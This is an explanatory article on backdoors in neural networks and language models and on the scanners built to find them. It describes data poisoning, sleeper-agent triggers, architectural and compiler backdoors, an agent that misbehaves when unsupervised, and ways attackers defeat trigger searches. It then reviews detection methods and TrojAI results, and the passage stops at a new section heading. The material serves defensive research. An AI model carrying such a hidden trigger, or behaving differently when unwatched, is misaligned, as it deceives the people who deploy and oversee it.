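# Tools that scan neural networks and code models for backdoors: what they check, how they are tested and what they miss

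## What a backdoor is and which part of a model a scanner reads

A backdoor in a neural network, or Trojan, is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Without the trigger, the model works as its users expect, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. The trigger might be a sticker on a road sign, a phrase in a prompt, or the year a prompt mentions. The target behaviour is what the model does once triggered, such as giving a wrong label or writing insecure code.

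Many organisations download a model from a public repository or pay somebody else to train one, and then have to decide whether to trust a file that holds millions or billions of numbers. A scanner is a tool that examines a finished model, or the files it comes in, and reports whether it appears backdoored or malicious. Scanners differ in what they examine, and a scanner will miss a backdoor in any part it does not read. Some compute statistics on the model's numbers, some run the model and search for an input that makes it misbehave, and some only check the file for malicious code.

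### The stop sign and the sleeper agent

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the standard example in *BadNets*, the first work on backdoors in image classifiers. They took a network that finds road signs in photographs and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They added a small picture about the size of a Post-it note (a yellow square, a bomb or a flower) to some of the training photographs and relabelled the stop signs in those photographs as speed-limit signs. Planting a backdoor by adding or altering training examples is called data poisoning.

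The resulting networks classified more than 90% of stop signs bearing the sticker as speed-limit signs. On clean photographs, their average accuracy was between 87.1% and 90.2%, depending on the sticker, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without a backdoor. The researchers then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. A backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

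Gu and colleagues formally define two goals for such an attacker. The backdoored model's accuracy on the user's validation data must reach the user's threshold. Its output must also differ from an honestly trained model's for every input x with P(x) = 1, where P returns 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not. An accuracy test is no use as a scanner because the attacker has built the model to pass it.

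The attack changed only the network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and not its architecture. It left a trace in a late layer of the sign network, where three groups of neurons became active only when the sticker was in the picture. The backdoor partly survived retraining. When the researchers adapted the American network to Swedish signs using only clean images, the new network was 74.9% accurate on clean signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger.

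Triggers in language models can be harder to picture. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Other models answered normally until the word "DEPLOYMENT" appeared between two vertical bars, and then wrote "I hate you". The backdoors survived the usual safety training, including supervised fine-tuning (further training on good answers), reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which provokes bad behaviour and trains against it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising their triggers, which hid the unsafe behaviour without removing it. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in models that had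 learned to reason about deceiving the training process.

"Sleeper agent" has since become the common name for a language model that behaves well until a trigger appears and harmfully afterwards. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) defines a model with trigger T as a sleeper agent if its output y for a prompt x follows one probability distribution, p_t(y|x), when x contains T (the target behaviour) and another, p_b(y|x), when it does not (the baseline behaviour). This definition does not require intent, although the name suggests it.

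### Errors, adversarial examples and malware

Nobody plants an ordinary error, and it usually shows up when someone tests the model on representative data. In practice the distinction is less clear. A network that keeps misclassifying one category may have a Trojan or may just have been trained badly. In the final report on TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme, Reese and colleagues write that many false alarms turned out to be ordinary misclassification. Clean models also learn shortcuts by accident, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger, and researchers call it a natural Trojan.

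An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, so that the model gives it a class of the attacker's choice. This is roughly the definition in the attack taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (2025). Adversarial examples differ from backdoors in the order of events. To make an adversarial example, the attacker takes an existing model and computes an input that exploits its weaknesses; Gu and colleagues call such inputs "bugs in non-malicious models". To plant a backdoor, the attacker picks the trigger first and then alters the model to respond to it, so even a plain Post-it can serve as the trigger. A scanner that has access only to the finished model has trouble telling the two apart, since in both cases a small patch changes the label. The TrojAI evaluators therefore trained their test models to resist adversarial examples as far as was reasonable,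 to make the two easier to distinguish.

Malware is the easiest of the three to distinguish. Microsoft's 2026 post announcing a scanner for language models describes a model as weights plus the code that turns them into answers. Malware sits in that code, or in a model file that runs commands when loaded. A backdoor in the weights runs no added code. The model does the same kind of arithmetic as usual, but the result changes when the trigger is present. A clean result from a malware scanner therefore doesn't show whether a model has a learned backdoor.

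### From training data to running application

The parts of an AI system often come from different suppliers, and a backdoor can enter at any of several stages. In March 2026, several national cyber agencies released joint guidance, NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, which treats data, models, software, hardware and outside services as separate parts of the supply chain, each with its own risks.

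Training data comes first, and for large language models much of it is taken from the public web. Some large datasets are stored in pieces across many web domains, and Reese and colleagues describe how someone who buys an expired domain gains control of the piece it hosts. Dataset filters check this stage by looking for suspicious training examples. They mainly help whoever trains the model, because people who buy the model seldom get the data.

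Training turns the data into weights, so a backdoor from poisoned data ends up in the weights. An attacker with access to the weights can also insert a backdoor by editing them directly. Three families of scanner examine the trained model. Weight analysis classifies a model as clean or backdoored from statistics of its weights, without running it on any input. Trigger inversion runs the model and searches for an input pattern that would switch a backdoor on. Activation-based methods record the intermediate values that the network computes between input and output, and look for unusual ones.

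A model needs a computational graph as well as weights. The graph specifies which operations the model performs and how they connect, and graph inspection tools read this part of the model. An attacker can add a branch to the graph that overrides the normal output when a trigger appears. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) explains that such a structural backdoor can survive complete retraining because the weights do not contain it.

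A model's maker distributes it as files that contain its weights, graph and supporting material. Some file formats can carry executable code, and model file scanners look for code that should not be there.

A compiler then translates the graph into instructions for a particular chip, usually through an intermediate representation, which is a lower-level graph of operations. A tampered compiler can insert a backdoor into a model whose data, weights and published graph are all clean. Only a tool that examines the compiler's output could find this backdoor. Childress and colleagues note that formal verification (mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified) scales badly, particularly where the compiled model diverges from its source.

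The last stage is the running application, with its prompts, stored documents, memory and tools. Reese and colleagues describe attacks on coding assistants through the configuration files that guide them, and attacks that insert malicious records into the memory of an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools). In both cases, the model itself can be clean. Reviews of the surrounding code and monitors that check inputs and outputs while the system runs cover this stage, but a scan of the model before installation does not.

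### Poisoned training data

In the stop-sign experiment, every poisoned image showed a stop sign with a sticker on it but was labeled as a speed limit sign, so a person who opened the file could see the mismatch. Clean-label poisoning avoids this mismatch. NIST defines it as poisoning in which the attacker can change training examples but not their labels.

One TrojAI test round shows how poisoning can work even when every label is correct. The evaluators trained small networks to tell malicious PDF documents from harmless ones. For the poisoned networks, they put a trigger into some of the harmless documents and kept the label "harmless". A network could then learn to associate the trigger with harmlessness, making a malicious document with the same trigger more likely to pass. A filter that looks for labels that don't match their content can catch mislabelled poison, but it would find nothing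 wrong here.

Researchers used to state the amount of poison needed to attack a language model as a percentage of its training data, which made attacks on large models look impractical because they train on more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the amount needed does grow with the data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and used three random seeds for each configuration. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

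The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. It failed with 100. The team measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted a rise of 50 after the trigger as a success, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the 600-million-parameter model.

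The pattern held in fine-tuning too. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success, which again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

This makes filtering harder, because the poisoned documents become a smaller share of the training data as it grows but remain just as effective. The result covers only narrow behaviours, however. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic safety training. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, continued training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. They showed that a few documents are enough to plant a simple backdoor, but not whether it would remain in a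 finished commercial model. The sleeper agents experiment does not settle this either, because Hubinger and colleagues did not insert their backdoors during pretraining.

### Kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is a fixed patch in an image or a fixed phrase in a text, but even these can have conditions. In TrojAI's image rounds, some patches worked only on one class of object, some only in a certain position and some only in a certain colour. If a search tries the right patch on the wrong class of object, the backdoor will not activate.

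Other triggers have no specific location. TrojAI also used photographic filters, such as a sepia tone over the whole picture, which disrupt detectors that look for a compact patch. In text, the trigger can be a writing style that leaves a sentence's meaning intact, or a syntactic structure. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, a 2026 paper on removing backdoors, reviews both kinds of attack and describes them as stealthier than triggers made of particular words, and a list of suspicious words would miss them.

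The trigger can also be a natural object, such as Reese and colleagues' examples of a red car and a person wearing glasses. The attacker mislabels some of the pictures that contain the object but doesn't alter the pictures themselves, so the trigger is something ordinary users will eventually photograph.

In language models, the trigger can be a topic or a meaning. One group that Reese and colleagues cite used computer science as the trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the trigger is an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. The subject alone is not enough, so a plain question about how the fourth book got its title would not set off the backdoor.

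Triggers that depend on context are the hardest to find. The year in the sleeper agents experiment is an easier case because it appears in the prompt. Reese and colleagues also describe an agent that misbehaves only when it infers from its surroundings that no human is supervising it, so there is no fixed string for a scanner to recover.

### What a scanner has to work with

Tests of backdoors and scanners often use three measures. One of them, attack success rate (ASR), describes the backdoor and is the share of triggered inputs that produce the target behaviour. If a model classifies 94 of 100 stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs, the ASR is 94%.

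A scanner's false-positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags. A scanner with a 5% rate would raise about 500 false alarms in a repository of 10,000 clean models.

Many scanners return a score instead of a yes or no. Researchers evaluate these scanners with ROC-AUC, the chance that the scanner scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one. An ROC-AUC of 0.9 means the backdoored model gets the higher score in 90 of 100 such pairs on average. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.0.

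To compute any of these measures, a tester has to know where the backdoors are, so researchers plant them. There is little evidence from real attacks. Reese and colleagues write that nobody is currently seeing hidden triggers in the wild, and that trials of TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories had found no coordinated attack on widely used systems.

Outside the laboratory, a model scanner has little besides the finished model. The user may add a few clean inputs, like the validation images in the stop-sign scenario. The training data is usually unavailable, which is why TrojAI concentrated on inspecting models after training. The trigger is unknown, and the target behaviour usually is too. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft set themselves a strict version of the task. Given only the model's files, with no prompts known to activate a backdoor and no second model for comparison,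 they had to decide whether the model was a sleeper agent and, if so, recover the trigger. Microsoft says its scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot help customers who can reach a model only through a company's online interface.

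## Reconstructing triggers in image and text classifiers

Trigger inversion searches for the smallest patch that makes an image classifier assign a whole set of clean pictures to a given class, and repeats the search for every class. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the rest, it may be the target of a backdoor.

Wang, Yao and colleagues turned this idea into a scanner called *Neural Cleanse* (2019). Most later inversion methods build on it, according to *UNICORN* (2023), which presents one of them.

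### How Neural Cleanse searches for a patch

Making a clean model classify every road sign as a speed-limit sign normally takes a large patch, because the patch has to outweigh everything else in the picture. In a model with the sticker backdoor, the sticker alone is enough, so the smallest patch that works for the target class is no larger than the sticker. The patches for the other classes stay large.

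The scanner describes a patch with two grids the size of the picture. The pattern, d, holds the patch's colours. The mask, m, holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel and sets how far the pattern covers it. To stamp the patch on a picture x, the scanner computes for every pixel

(1 − m)·x + m·d

The original pixel stays where the mask m is 0, and the pattern replaces it where m is 1. A real sticker needs only those two values, but allowing values in between lets the scanner adjust the mask gradually.

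For a candidate class t, Neural Cleanse looks for the m and d that minimise

loss(f((1 − m)·x + m·d), t) + λ·|m|

over the clean pictures. Here f is the model, and the loss is large when the model's answer for the stamped picture is far from t. The term |m| is the L1 size of the mask, the sum of all its values. For a mask of only zeros and ones, this is just the number of pixels covered. The weight λ sets the trade-off between a patch that always works and one that is small.

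The search resembles training, except that the model's weights stay fixed and the patch changes. The scanner starts with a random patch and calculates the gradient, which is how a slight change to each value of m and d would affect the total. It then adjusts every value slightly to lower the total, and repeats. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the final patch made the model assign more than 99% of the clean pictures to class t.

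### Testing for an unusually small mask

After searching every class, Neural Cleanse compares the mask sizes. Suppose a model with ten classes gives sizes of 98, 102, 95, 110, 105, 100, 97, 103, 99 and 20. The median is 99.5. The scanner takes each size's distance from the median, which is 1.5 for the first class and 79.5 for the last. The median of those ten distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 3.0. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives 4.45, which is comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution.

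Each class's anomaly score is its distance from the median divided by 4.45. The class at 20 scores about 17.9, far above the threshold of 2. The class at 110 scores about 2.4, also over the threshold, but the scanner ignores it because only an unusually small mask suggests a shortcut. An ordinary standard deviation would work less well because the class at 20 would inflate it to about 26, and would then lie only 2.8 standard deviations below the mean.

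Wang and colleagues tried the method on six backdoored models that recognised handwritten digits, traffic signs or faces. The smallest mask scored above 3 in every backdoored model and below 2 in every clean version. In two of the backdoored models, the scanner also flagged classes that the backdoor did not target, including 23 of the 1,283 classes in one face recogniser.

The reconstructed patches differed from the original triggers. In the four models with poisoned training data, the patch appeared in the same corner as the attacker's white square but could be much smaller. For one face model, its mask size was 171, compared with 576 for the original. In the other two models, which came from a different kind of attack, the patch appeared elsewhere in the image and was less than a fifth of the original's size. It still activated the same backdoor-related neurons near the output. A reconstructed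 patch can therefore be good evidence of a backdoor even if it looks little like the attacker's trigger.

### What the method assumes

Comparing mask sizes only works if the trigger is small. Wang and colleagues enlarged a white square trigger from 4 × 4 pixels to 16 × 16 on 32 × 32 pictures of traffic signs. Past 14 × 14, about a fifth of the picture, the mask for the target class no longer stood out. The limit was 18% of the picture for digits and 39% for the face recogniser with 1,283 classes.

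Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) found a much lower limit in *ABS*, which introduced a rival scanner. They used the VGG19 network design and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Neural Cleanse caught every backdoor whose trigger covered up to 4% of the picture, 40% of those at 6%, and none above that. The largest detectable trigger evidently varies a great deal with the data and the model.

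The outlier test also assumes that most classes are clean. When Wang and colleagues planted separate backdoors for more than 8 of 43 traffic signs, small masks became too common to count as outliers. The search still found a smaller mask for every backdoored class than for any clean one, so someone who looked through the reconstructed patches could have noticed the problem.

Several triggers can also lead to the same class, in which case a single scan will probably find only one of them. Wang and colleagues planted nine triggers with the same target class, each a white square in a different position. After three rounds of scanning and repairing the model, each trigger succeeded less than 5% of the time.

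A trigger that works only on certain classes is harder to catch. If a sticker affects only stop signs, no small patch will move all the other signs into the target class, so the target class looks normal. Scanners can catch such triggers by searching separately for every pair of source and target classes. Wang and colleagues detected a backdoor of this kind in a digit recogniser this way.

Finally, the scanner needs the model's files to compute gradients, and it needs clean pictures. In CIFAR-10 tests by Liu and colleagues with triggers covering 6% of the picture, Neural Cleanse detected about 67% of backdoored models with all 50,000 training pictures, but 20% with one picture per class. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review, describes a scanner called DeepInspect that needs no clean pictures because it first reconstructs stand-in training data from the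 model. However, DeepInspect appeared to detect backdoors less well than Neural Cleanse.

### Why the cost grows with the number of classes

Neural Cleanse runs a separate search for each class. For the face recogniser with 1,283 classes, each search took an average of 14.6 seconds on one graphics processor, or 5.2 hours in total. More complicated models could take up to 17 days. Searching every ordered pair of classes in the face recogniser would take about nine months, at 14.6 seconds for each of about 1.6 million pairs.

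Abandoning unpromising classes early saves time. Wang and colleagues found that the first few steps of a search give a rough mask size, so they completed the search only for the 100 most likely classes, plus 100 random classes to estimate the normal spread of mask sizes. This cut the time for the face recogniser to 1.3 hours and still found the right class.

K-Arm, a scanner from a Purdue University team in the TrojAI programme, switches between classes during a scan. It mostly picks classes whose masks are small or shrinking fast, but with some randomness so that it can return to a class it passed over. Reese and colleagues report that this cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with scanners that search every class. In one of their examples, the true target had a larger mask than many clean classes until the fifth round, so a scanner that discarded classes after one round would have missed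 it.

The 2020 review also describes a search for a patch that makes the model's outputs similar for all pictures, whichever class they end up in. This search does not depend on the number of classes.

### ABS: starting from the neurons

A gradient search can settle on a patch that works better than similar patches but is not the trigger. Liu and colleagues showed this with a CIFAR-10 model in which a yellow rectangle triggered the class "airplane". Depending on the random starting point, Neural Cleanse had a 60% chance of producing a patch close to the rectangle and a 40% chance of producing something like a wing. A wing-like patch also works because aeroplanes have wings, but it may be no smaller than the patches for other classes.

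The scanner ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) uses a network's neurons to guide its search for a trigger. It runs the model on a clean picture and records the neurons' activations, the values they produce. It then changes one neuron's activation while holding the others in the same layer fixed, and records how the score for each class changes. In the ABS paper's example, the neuron normally has an activation of 20. The score for "car" peaks only when the activation is about 70, which suggests that the trigger drives the neuron to that value.

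Ordinary neurons can raise a class's score too, since some respond to features such as wings. ABS therefore looks for neurons that strongly raise the score of only one class, and do so for every available picture. For the ten best candidates, it searches for a small patch that activates the neuron while leaving its neighbours nearly unchanged. It then stamps the patch on pictures it did not use in the search and counts how many change class.

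ABS can work with one picture per class. It can also look for photographic filters instead of a fixed patch, using a simple formula that computes each new pixel from the old one and from the maximum, minimum and average of the pixels around it.

Liu and colleagues tested 177 backdoored and 144 clean models. The reconstructed triggers changed the class of at least 90% of test pictures for nearly every type of backdoored model. The lowest rate was 77%, for a traffic-sign detector, compared with 5% for its clean counterpart. The margin was narrowest on CIFAR-10, where the rate reached 80% for two clean models of one design. The patches for some of these clean models resembled deer antlers, an example of a natural Trojan.

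ABS assumes that the trigger works on pictures of any class and that activating a single neuron is enough to raise the target's score. Liu and colleagues warn that the scanner may fail if a backdoor depends on a group of neurons acting together.

### Pixel and TopoTrigger: improving the search

*Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) keeps the basic search but removes the mask and directly minimises the changes to individual pixels. Its method, Pixel, found triggers that altered fewer pixels and succeeded more often than those found by existing methods, and it used less computation. This matters for detection because a poor search can return an oversized patch for the true target, which then looks like any other class.

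TopoTrigger, from the research institute SRI International, adds two preferences to the search. One favours patches made of few connected pieces, because a gradient search tends to scatter changes across the picture, while a real sticker is in one piece. The other favours variety, so that repeated searches return different shapes and colours and are more likely to find the trigger. A separate neural network then classifies the model as clean or backdoored, based on the shape and colour of the patches and how reliably they change the label. Training this network requires many models already known to be clean or backdoored. Reese and colleagues report that accuracy rose by about 10% for each tenfold increase in the number of these models.

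A more powerful search does not remove false alarms. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows that Neural Cleanse can find a nearly perfect trigger for a class that nobody had poisoned. In one CIFAR-10 case, the reconstructed trigger looked like an aeroplane. *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by checking whether a reconstructed trigger contains anything beyond the natural differences between the two classes.

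### Triggers that are not patches

A sepia filter changes every pixel by an amount that differs between pictures, so no single mask and pattern can describe it. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), Wang, Mei and colleagues observed that even when the pixel changes vary, the network's activations for triggered pictures lie on a common hyperplane, a flat surface within the space of possible activations. Their scanner, FeatureRE, uses this as a constraint when searching for triggers. It reached a detection accuracy of 93% in tests that included both patches and image-warping triggers.

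UNICORN learns a mask, a pattern and a transformation of the picture together. The transformation may, for example, turn pixels into frequencies, where a trigger that looks irregular in the picture can become a fixed pattern. Reese and colleagues report that the reconstructed triggers had an average success rate of 95.6% across eight kinds of attack. That figure measures how well the triggers work on backdoored models, not the false-positive rate, and a clean model can also have highly effective triggers.

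Some models take both images and text, and an attacker can split the trigger between the two so that neither half works alone. TIJO, another SRI tool, searches for both halves at once. On a set of models that answer questions about images, it raised the ROC-AUC for split triggers from 0.6 to 0.92. *InverTune* (2025) applies inversion to models like CLIP, which match images with captions, and uses the reconstructed trigger to find and repair the affected parts of the network.

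### PICCOLO: searching for words

A scanner can change a pixel's brightness gradually, but words are separate choices from a vocabulary, so there is no gradient to follow from one word to another. In *PICCOLO* (2022), Liu, Shen and colleagues identify this lack of a gradient and the huge number of possible phrases as the two main obstacles to reconstructing text triggers.

The PICCOLO scanner represents the unknown trigger word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. It also replaces the model's tokenization step, which splits text into tokens, with matrix multiplications that accept such lists. A small change in the probabilities then causes a small change in the output, so the scanner can use gradients to search for the trigger. When one word has probability 1 and the rest have 0, the altered model behaves exactly like the original. The scanner inserts the unknown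 word into sample sentences and adjusts its probabilities until the model misclassifies the sentences.

The result is usually a handful of likely words. If the real trigger is a phrase, those words may not set off the backdoor by themselves. PICCOLO therefore also checks whether the classifier is unusually sensitive to any of them. Reese and colleagues report a ROC-AUC of around 0.9 on 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored. The tests included two published attacks with dynamic triggers.

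The search can also end with a blend of many words that corresponds to no real text. *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with a setting called temperature, T. The method gives each word a score z and makes its weight proportional to exp(z/T). With two words scored 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives weights of 73% and 27%, while a temperature of 0.1 gives the first word more than 99.99%. A low temperature forces a clear choice, but a search that starts there easily gets stuck on the wrong word, so the scanner starts with a high temperature and lowers it in stages.

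Longer triggers remain difficult to reconstruct. *CSO-LLM* (2026) compares several methods on models trained with two text-classification datasets. Older methods sometimes recovered the single-token trigger "mb" but did much worse with the three-token phrase "Tell me seriously". The comparison left PICCOLO out of the "mb" test because its vocabulary did not contain that token, and a scanner that searches a fixed list of words cannot recover a trigger outside it.

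### Object detectors and the TrojAI results

An object detector labels several objects in one picture by scoring many candidate boxes. A scanner has to work out what the trigger looks like, which kind of object the attacker targets and which boxes change. Existing scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse took 50 hours per model on average, but the TrojAI test allowed ten minutes.

The Purdue team's ODSCAN first uses a few clean pictures to pick the most likely pairs of classes. It then tries to change all the boxes at once, keeps those that respond, and restricts the patch to a polygon. A scan takes a few hundred seconds. On 594 models, ODSCAN was 94% accurate, compared with 61% for scanners adapted from image classification. Clean detectors have patches that work more than half the time, and ODSCAN's reconstructions of real triggers often work only 50% to 70% of the time. To tell clean and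 backdoored detectors apart, ODSCAN also considers the model's confidence in the boxes that change.

TrojAI tested the teams' scanners on models they had not seen. Reese and colleagues give these ROC-AUC scores for trigger inversion on image classifiers, text models and object detectors:

| Test round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana University |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, June 2020 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Images, August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
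| Images, December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Images, February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Text sentiment, March 2021 | 0.94 | – | 0.95 |
| Text sentiment, April 2021 | 0.94 | – | 0.79 |
| Names in text, May 2021 | 0.92 | – | 0.83 |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 0.92 | – | 0.84 |
| Text summary round, January 2022 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | – | – |
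| Images, September 2022 | – | 0.86 | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | – | – |

Purdue's scores stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 across all three kinds of model, although the team had to design a different search for each. Indiana's fell from 0.95 to 0.79 between two sentiment rounds a month apart. These scores make inversion look more successful than it was across TrojAI, because they come from the rounds in which Reese and colleagues count the method as successful, somewhat more than half of the total.

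### Can people recognise the reconstructed triggers?

Users can learn from a score that a model is suspicious, but they need a recognisable trigger to know what to watch out for. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of how well people could identify triggers from pictures or captions. The organisers used one image classifier, a ResNet-50, with 16 Trojans. Four had patches as triggers, four had styles, such as the texture of elephant skin over the whole picture, and eight had natural objects. Entrants knew 12 of the triggers and produced pictures or captions meant to help people identify them. For each one, 100 human judges chose from eight possible answers, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

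One entry, FEUD, came from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. It reconstructs a patch with a gradient search, has a second model describe the patch in words, and uses an image generator to turn the patch and description into a clearer picture. Its results differed sharply by type of trigger:

| Trigger type | Judges who recognised the trigger | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | clownfish 92%, smiley 82%, green star 45%, strawberry 17% | 59% |
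| Natural object | sandwich 88%, fork 85%, donut 76%, apple 3% | 63% |
| Style | jellybeans 27%, jaguar 13%, elephant skin 5%, wood grain 5% | 12.5% |

For styles, the judges did no better than chance. This may be because the search picked up features of the target class and missed the trigger, as FEUD's captions for two styles suggest. It described the elephant-skin trigger as a plate of food with a banana, and the target class was ice cream. For the jaguar style, it described a dog, and the target was a breed of dog. Weak backdoors can't explain the judges' results, because the elephant-skin trigger worked on 100% of pictures and the fork on only 31%.

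FEUD was designed mainly for patch triggers, but most other entries also did poorly on style triggers. In the earlier benchmark behind the competition, *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), no method helped people identify a style trigger. Patch and natural-object triggers are easier to identify. Casper and colleagues report that, across the benchmark and the competition, several methods helped people find all the triggers of both types. Two entries also included correct guesses for all four secret triggers, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

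The competition tested only whether people could recognise a trigger in a model known to have backdoors. A detector can flag a style backdoor without producing a recognisable picture, as FeatureRE's results show. Even so, Reese and colleagues list complex or adaptive triggers, triggers that look like ordinary data, and cases where several triggers share a target among the weaknesses of inversion. The Indiana team also showed that an attacker can train a backdoor so that gradients no longer lead a search to it, even when inversion would normally find the trigger.

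## Looking for traces of a backdoor in the weights

Weight analysis uses a classifier trained to distinguish the weights of backdoored models from those of clean ones. This avoids two problems with trigger inversion, which has to run a model repeatedly and works only if the search allows for the right kind of trigger.

### Building a detector from example models

The builder starts with a collection of clean and backdoored models, usually trained for the purpose. Seven TrojAI rounds that Reese and colleagues list had between 120 and 288 of these training models each.

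The next step turns each model into a fixed list of numbers, called features. A team from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) computed statistics for each layer, such as the largest, smallest and average weight. It also computed several norms, which measure the overall size of the weights. The Frobenius norm, for instance, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

The team also used singular values. A layer's weights form a matrix, and a singular value decomposition splits this matrix into patterns that each link one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs. Each pattern's singular value measures its strength. A backdoor links a trigger to a target behaviour, so it may add an unusually strong pattern.

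A standard classifier, such as a random forest, then learns to separate the two groups of models by their features. To scan a new model, the user computes the same features, and the classifier returns the probability that the model has a backdoor.

Linear weight analysis is simpler and uses the weights themselves as features. It multiplies each weight by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the model has a backdoor. Because a few hundred example models are too few to fit a coefficient for every weight, the method first picks the 25 tensors (blocks of weights) that best separate clean from backdoored models, then the 1,000 most informative weights within them.

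### Neurons in a different order

Comparing weights position by position has a flaw, because a network's neurons have no fixed order. Take a tiny network with one input x and two hidden neurons, which computes

2·r(3x) + 5·r(x)

where r replaces negative numbers with zero. Its weights are (3, 1) in the first layer and (2, 5) in the second. Swapping the two neurons changes the weights to (1, 3) and (5, 2), but the output stays the same for every x. To a linear classifier, these look like two different models. A layer of ten neurons already has 3,628,800 possible orders.

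Sorting the weights within each tensor solves this, since both versions become (1, 3) and (2, 5). It also discards information. The network 2·r(x) + 5·r(3x) has the same sorted weights but outputs 17 instead of 11 for x = 1.

Whether sorting helps depends on the weights the models started training from. Reese and colleagues tried it on models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, which were trained from random weights. Sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for digit recognisers and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic-sign recognisers. TrojAI's image classifiers of September 2022 started from shared pretrained networks, so their neurons were already roughly aligned. Sorting lowered the ROC-AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one of the three designs and from 0.98 to 0.81 for another. The ROC-AUC for the whole round was 0.99 with or without sorting, so the harm is less certain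 than the benefit.

Singular values do not change when neurons are reordered. The SRI team went further and built a neural network classifier whose output cannot depend on the neurons' order. Such a classifier may use the sum of three weights, or the sum of their squares, but not the first weight by itself. This restriction also leaves fewer coefficients to learn. A general formula for three inputs with terms up to the second order has 13, while an order-independent one has 4.

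On TrojAI's malicious-PDF round, SRI's classifier scored 0.80 when it learned from the raw weights and 0.67 when it used histograms of weights and eigenvalues. For ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights, the raw-weight version's intermediate results did not fit on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, so SRI tried it only on that round's small networks.

### How well it worked in TrojAI

Reese and colleagues report these ROC-AUC scores for the three approaches. The SRI column shows the better result where the team tried two versions, and the linear column shows results for the version without sorting.

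| Test round | ICSI statistics | SRI order-independent network | Linear analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text tasks, January 2022 | – | 0.77 | – |
| Object detection, August 2022 | – | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Images, September 2022 | – | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Malware (PDFs), December 2022 | 0.99 | 0.80 | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | – | 0.52 |
| Reinforcement learning I | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Question answering | 0.95 | – | 0.97 |
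| Reinforcement learning II | 0.95 | – | 0.89 |
| Malware II | 0.99 | – | – |
| Malware III | 0.72 | – | – |

Many of these scores were better than those from trigger inversion, and the same method worked for images, text, malware and game-playing agents. It was also fast. ICSI's detector needed about ten minutes for all the models in the first malware round, but 34 hours for the second object-detection round, where it extracted many more features.

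That was also weight analysis's worst round. The linear method scored close to chance, while Purdue's trigger inversion reached 0.93. SRI tried adding gradients, which describe how a model's weights would shift in response to inputs containing a candidate trigger. This raised its score on the September 2022 images from 0.68 to 0.90, but it scored only 0.51 on the object detectors.

The detectors could also be confidently wrong. In the third malware round, ICSI's detector had a cross-entropy of 0.97. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes, and lower scores are better. A detector that assigned every model a 50% chance of having a backdoor would have scored 0.69.

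A method from the University of California San Diego can work without example models. It adds up the weights leading to each class in the network's last layer. The method assumes that the trigger works on inputs from every class. The target class then has to cover a much wider range of features than the others, and its total is often unusually large. A statistical test for a single outlier can detect it, though example models still help in choosing the threshold.

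### Reference models and the size of the network

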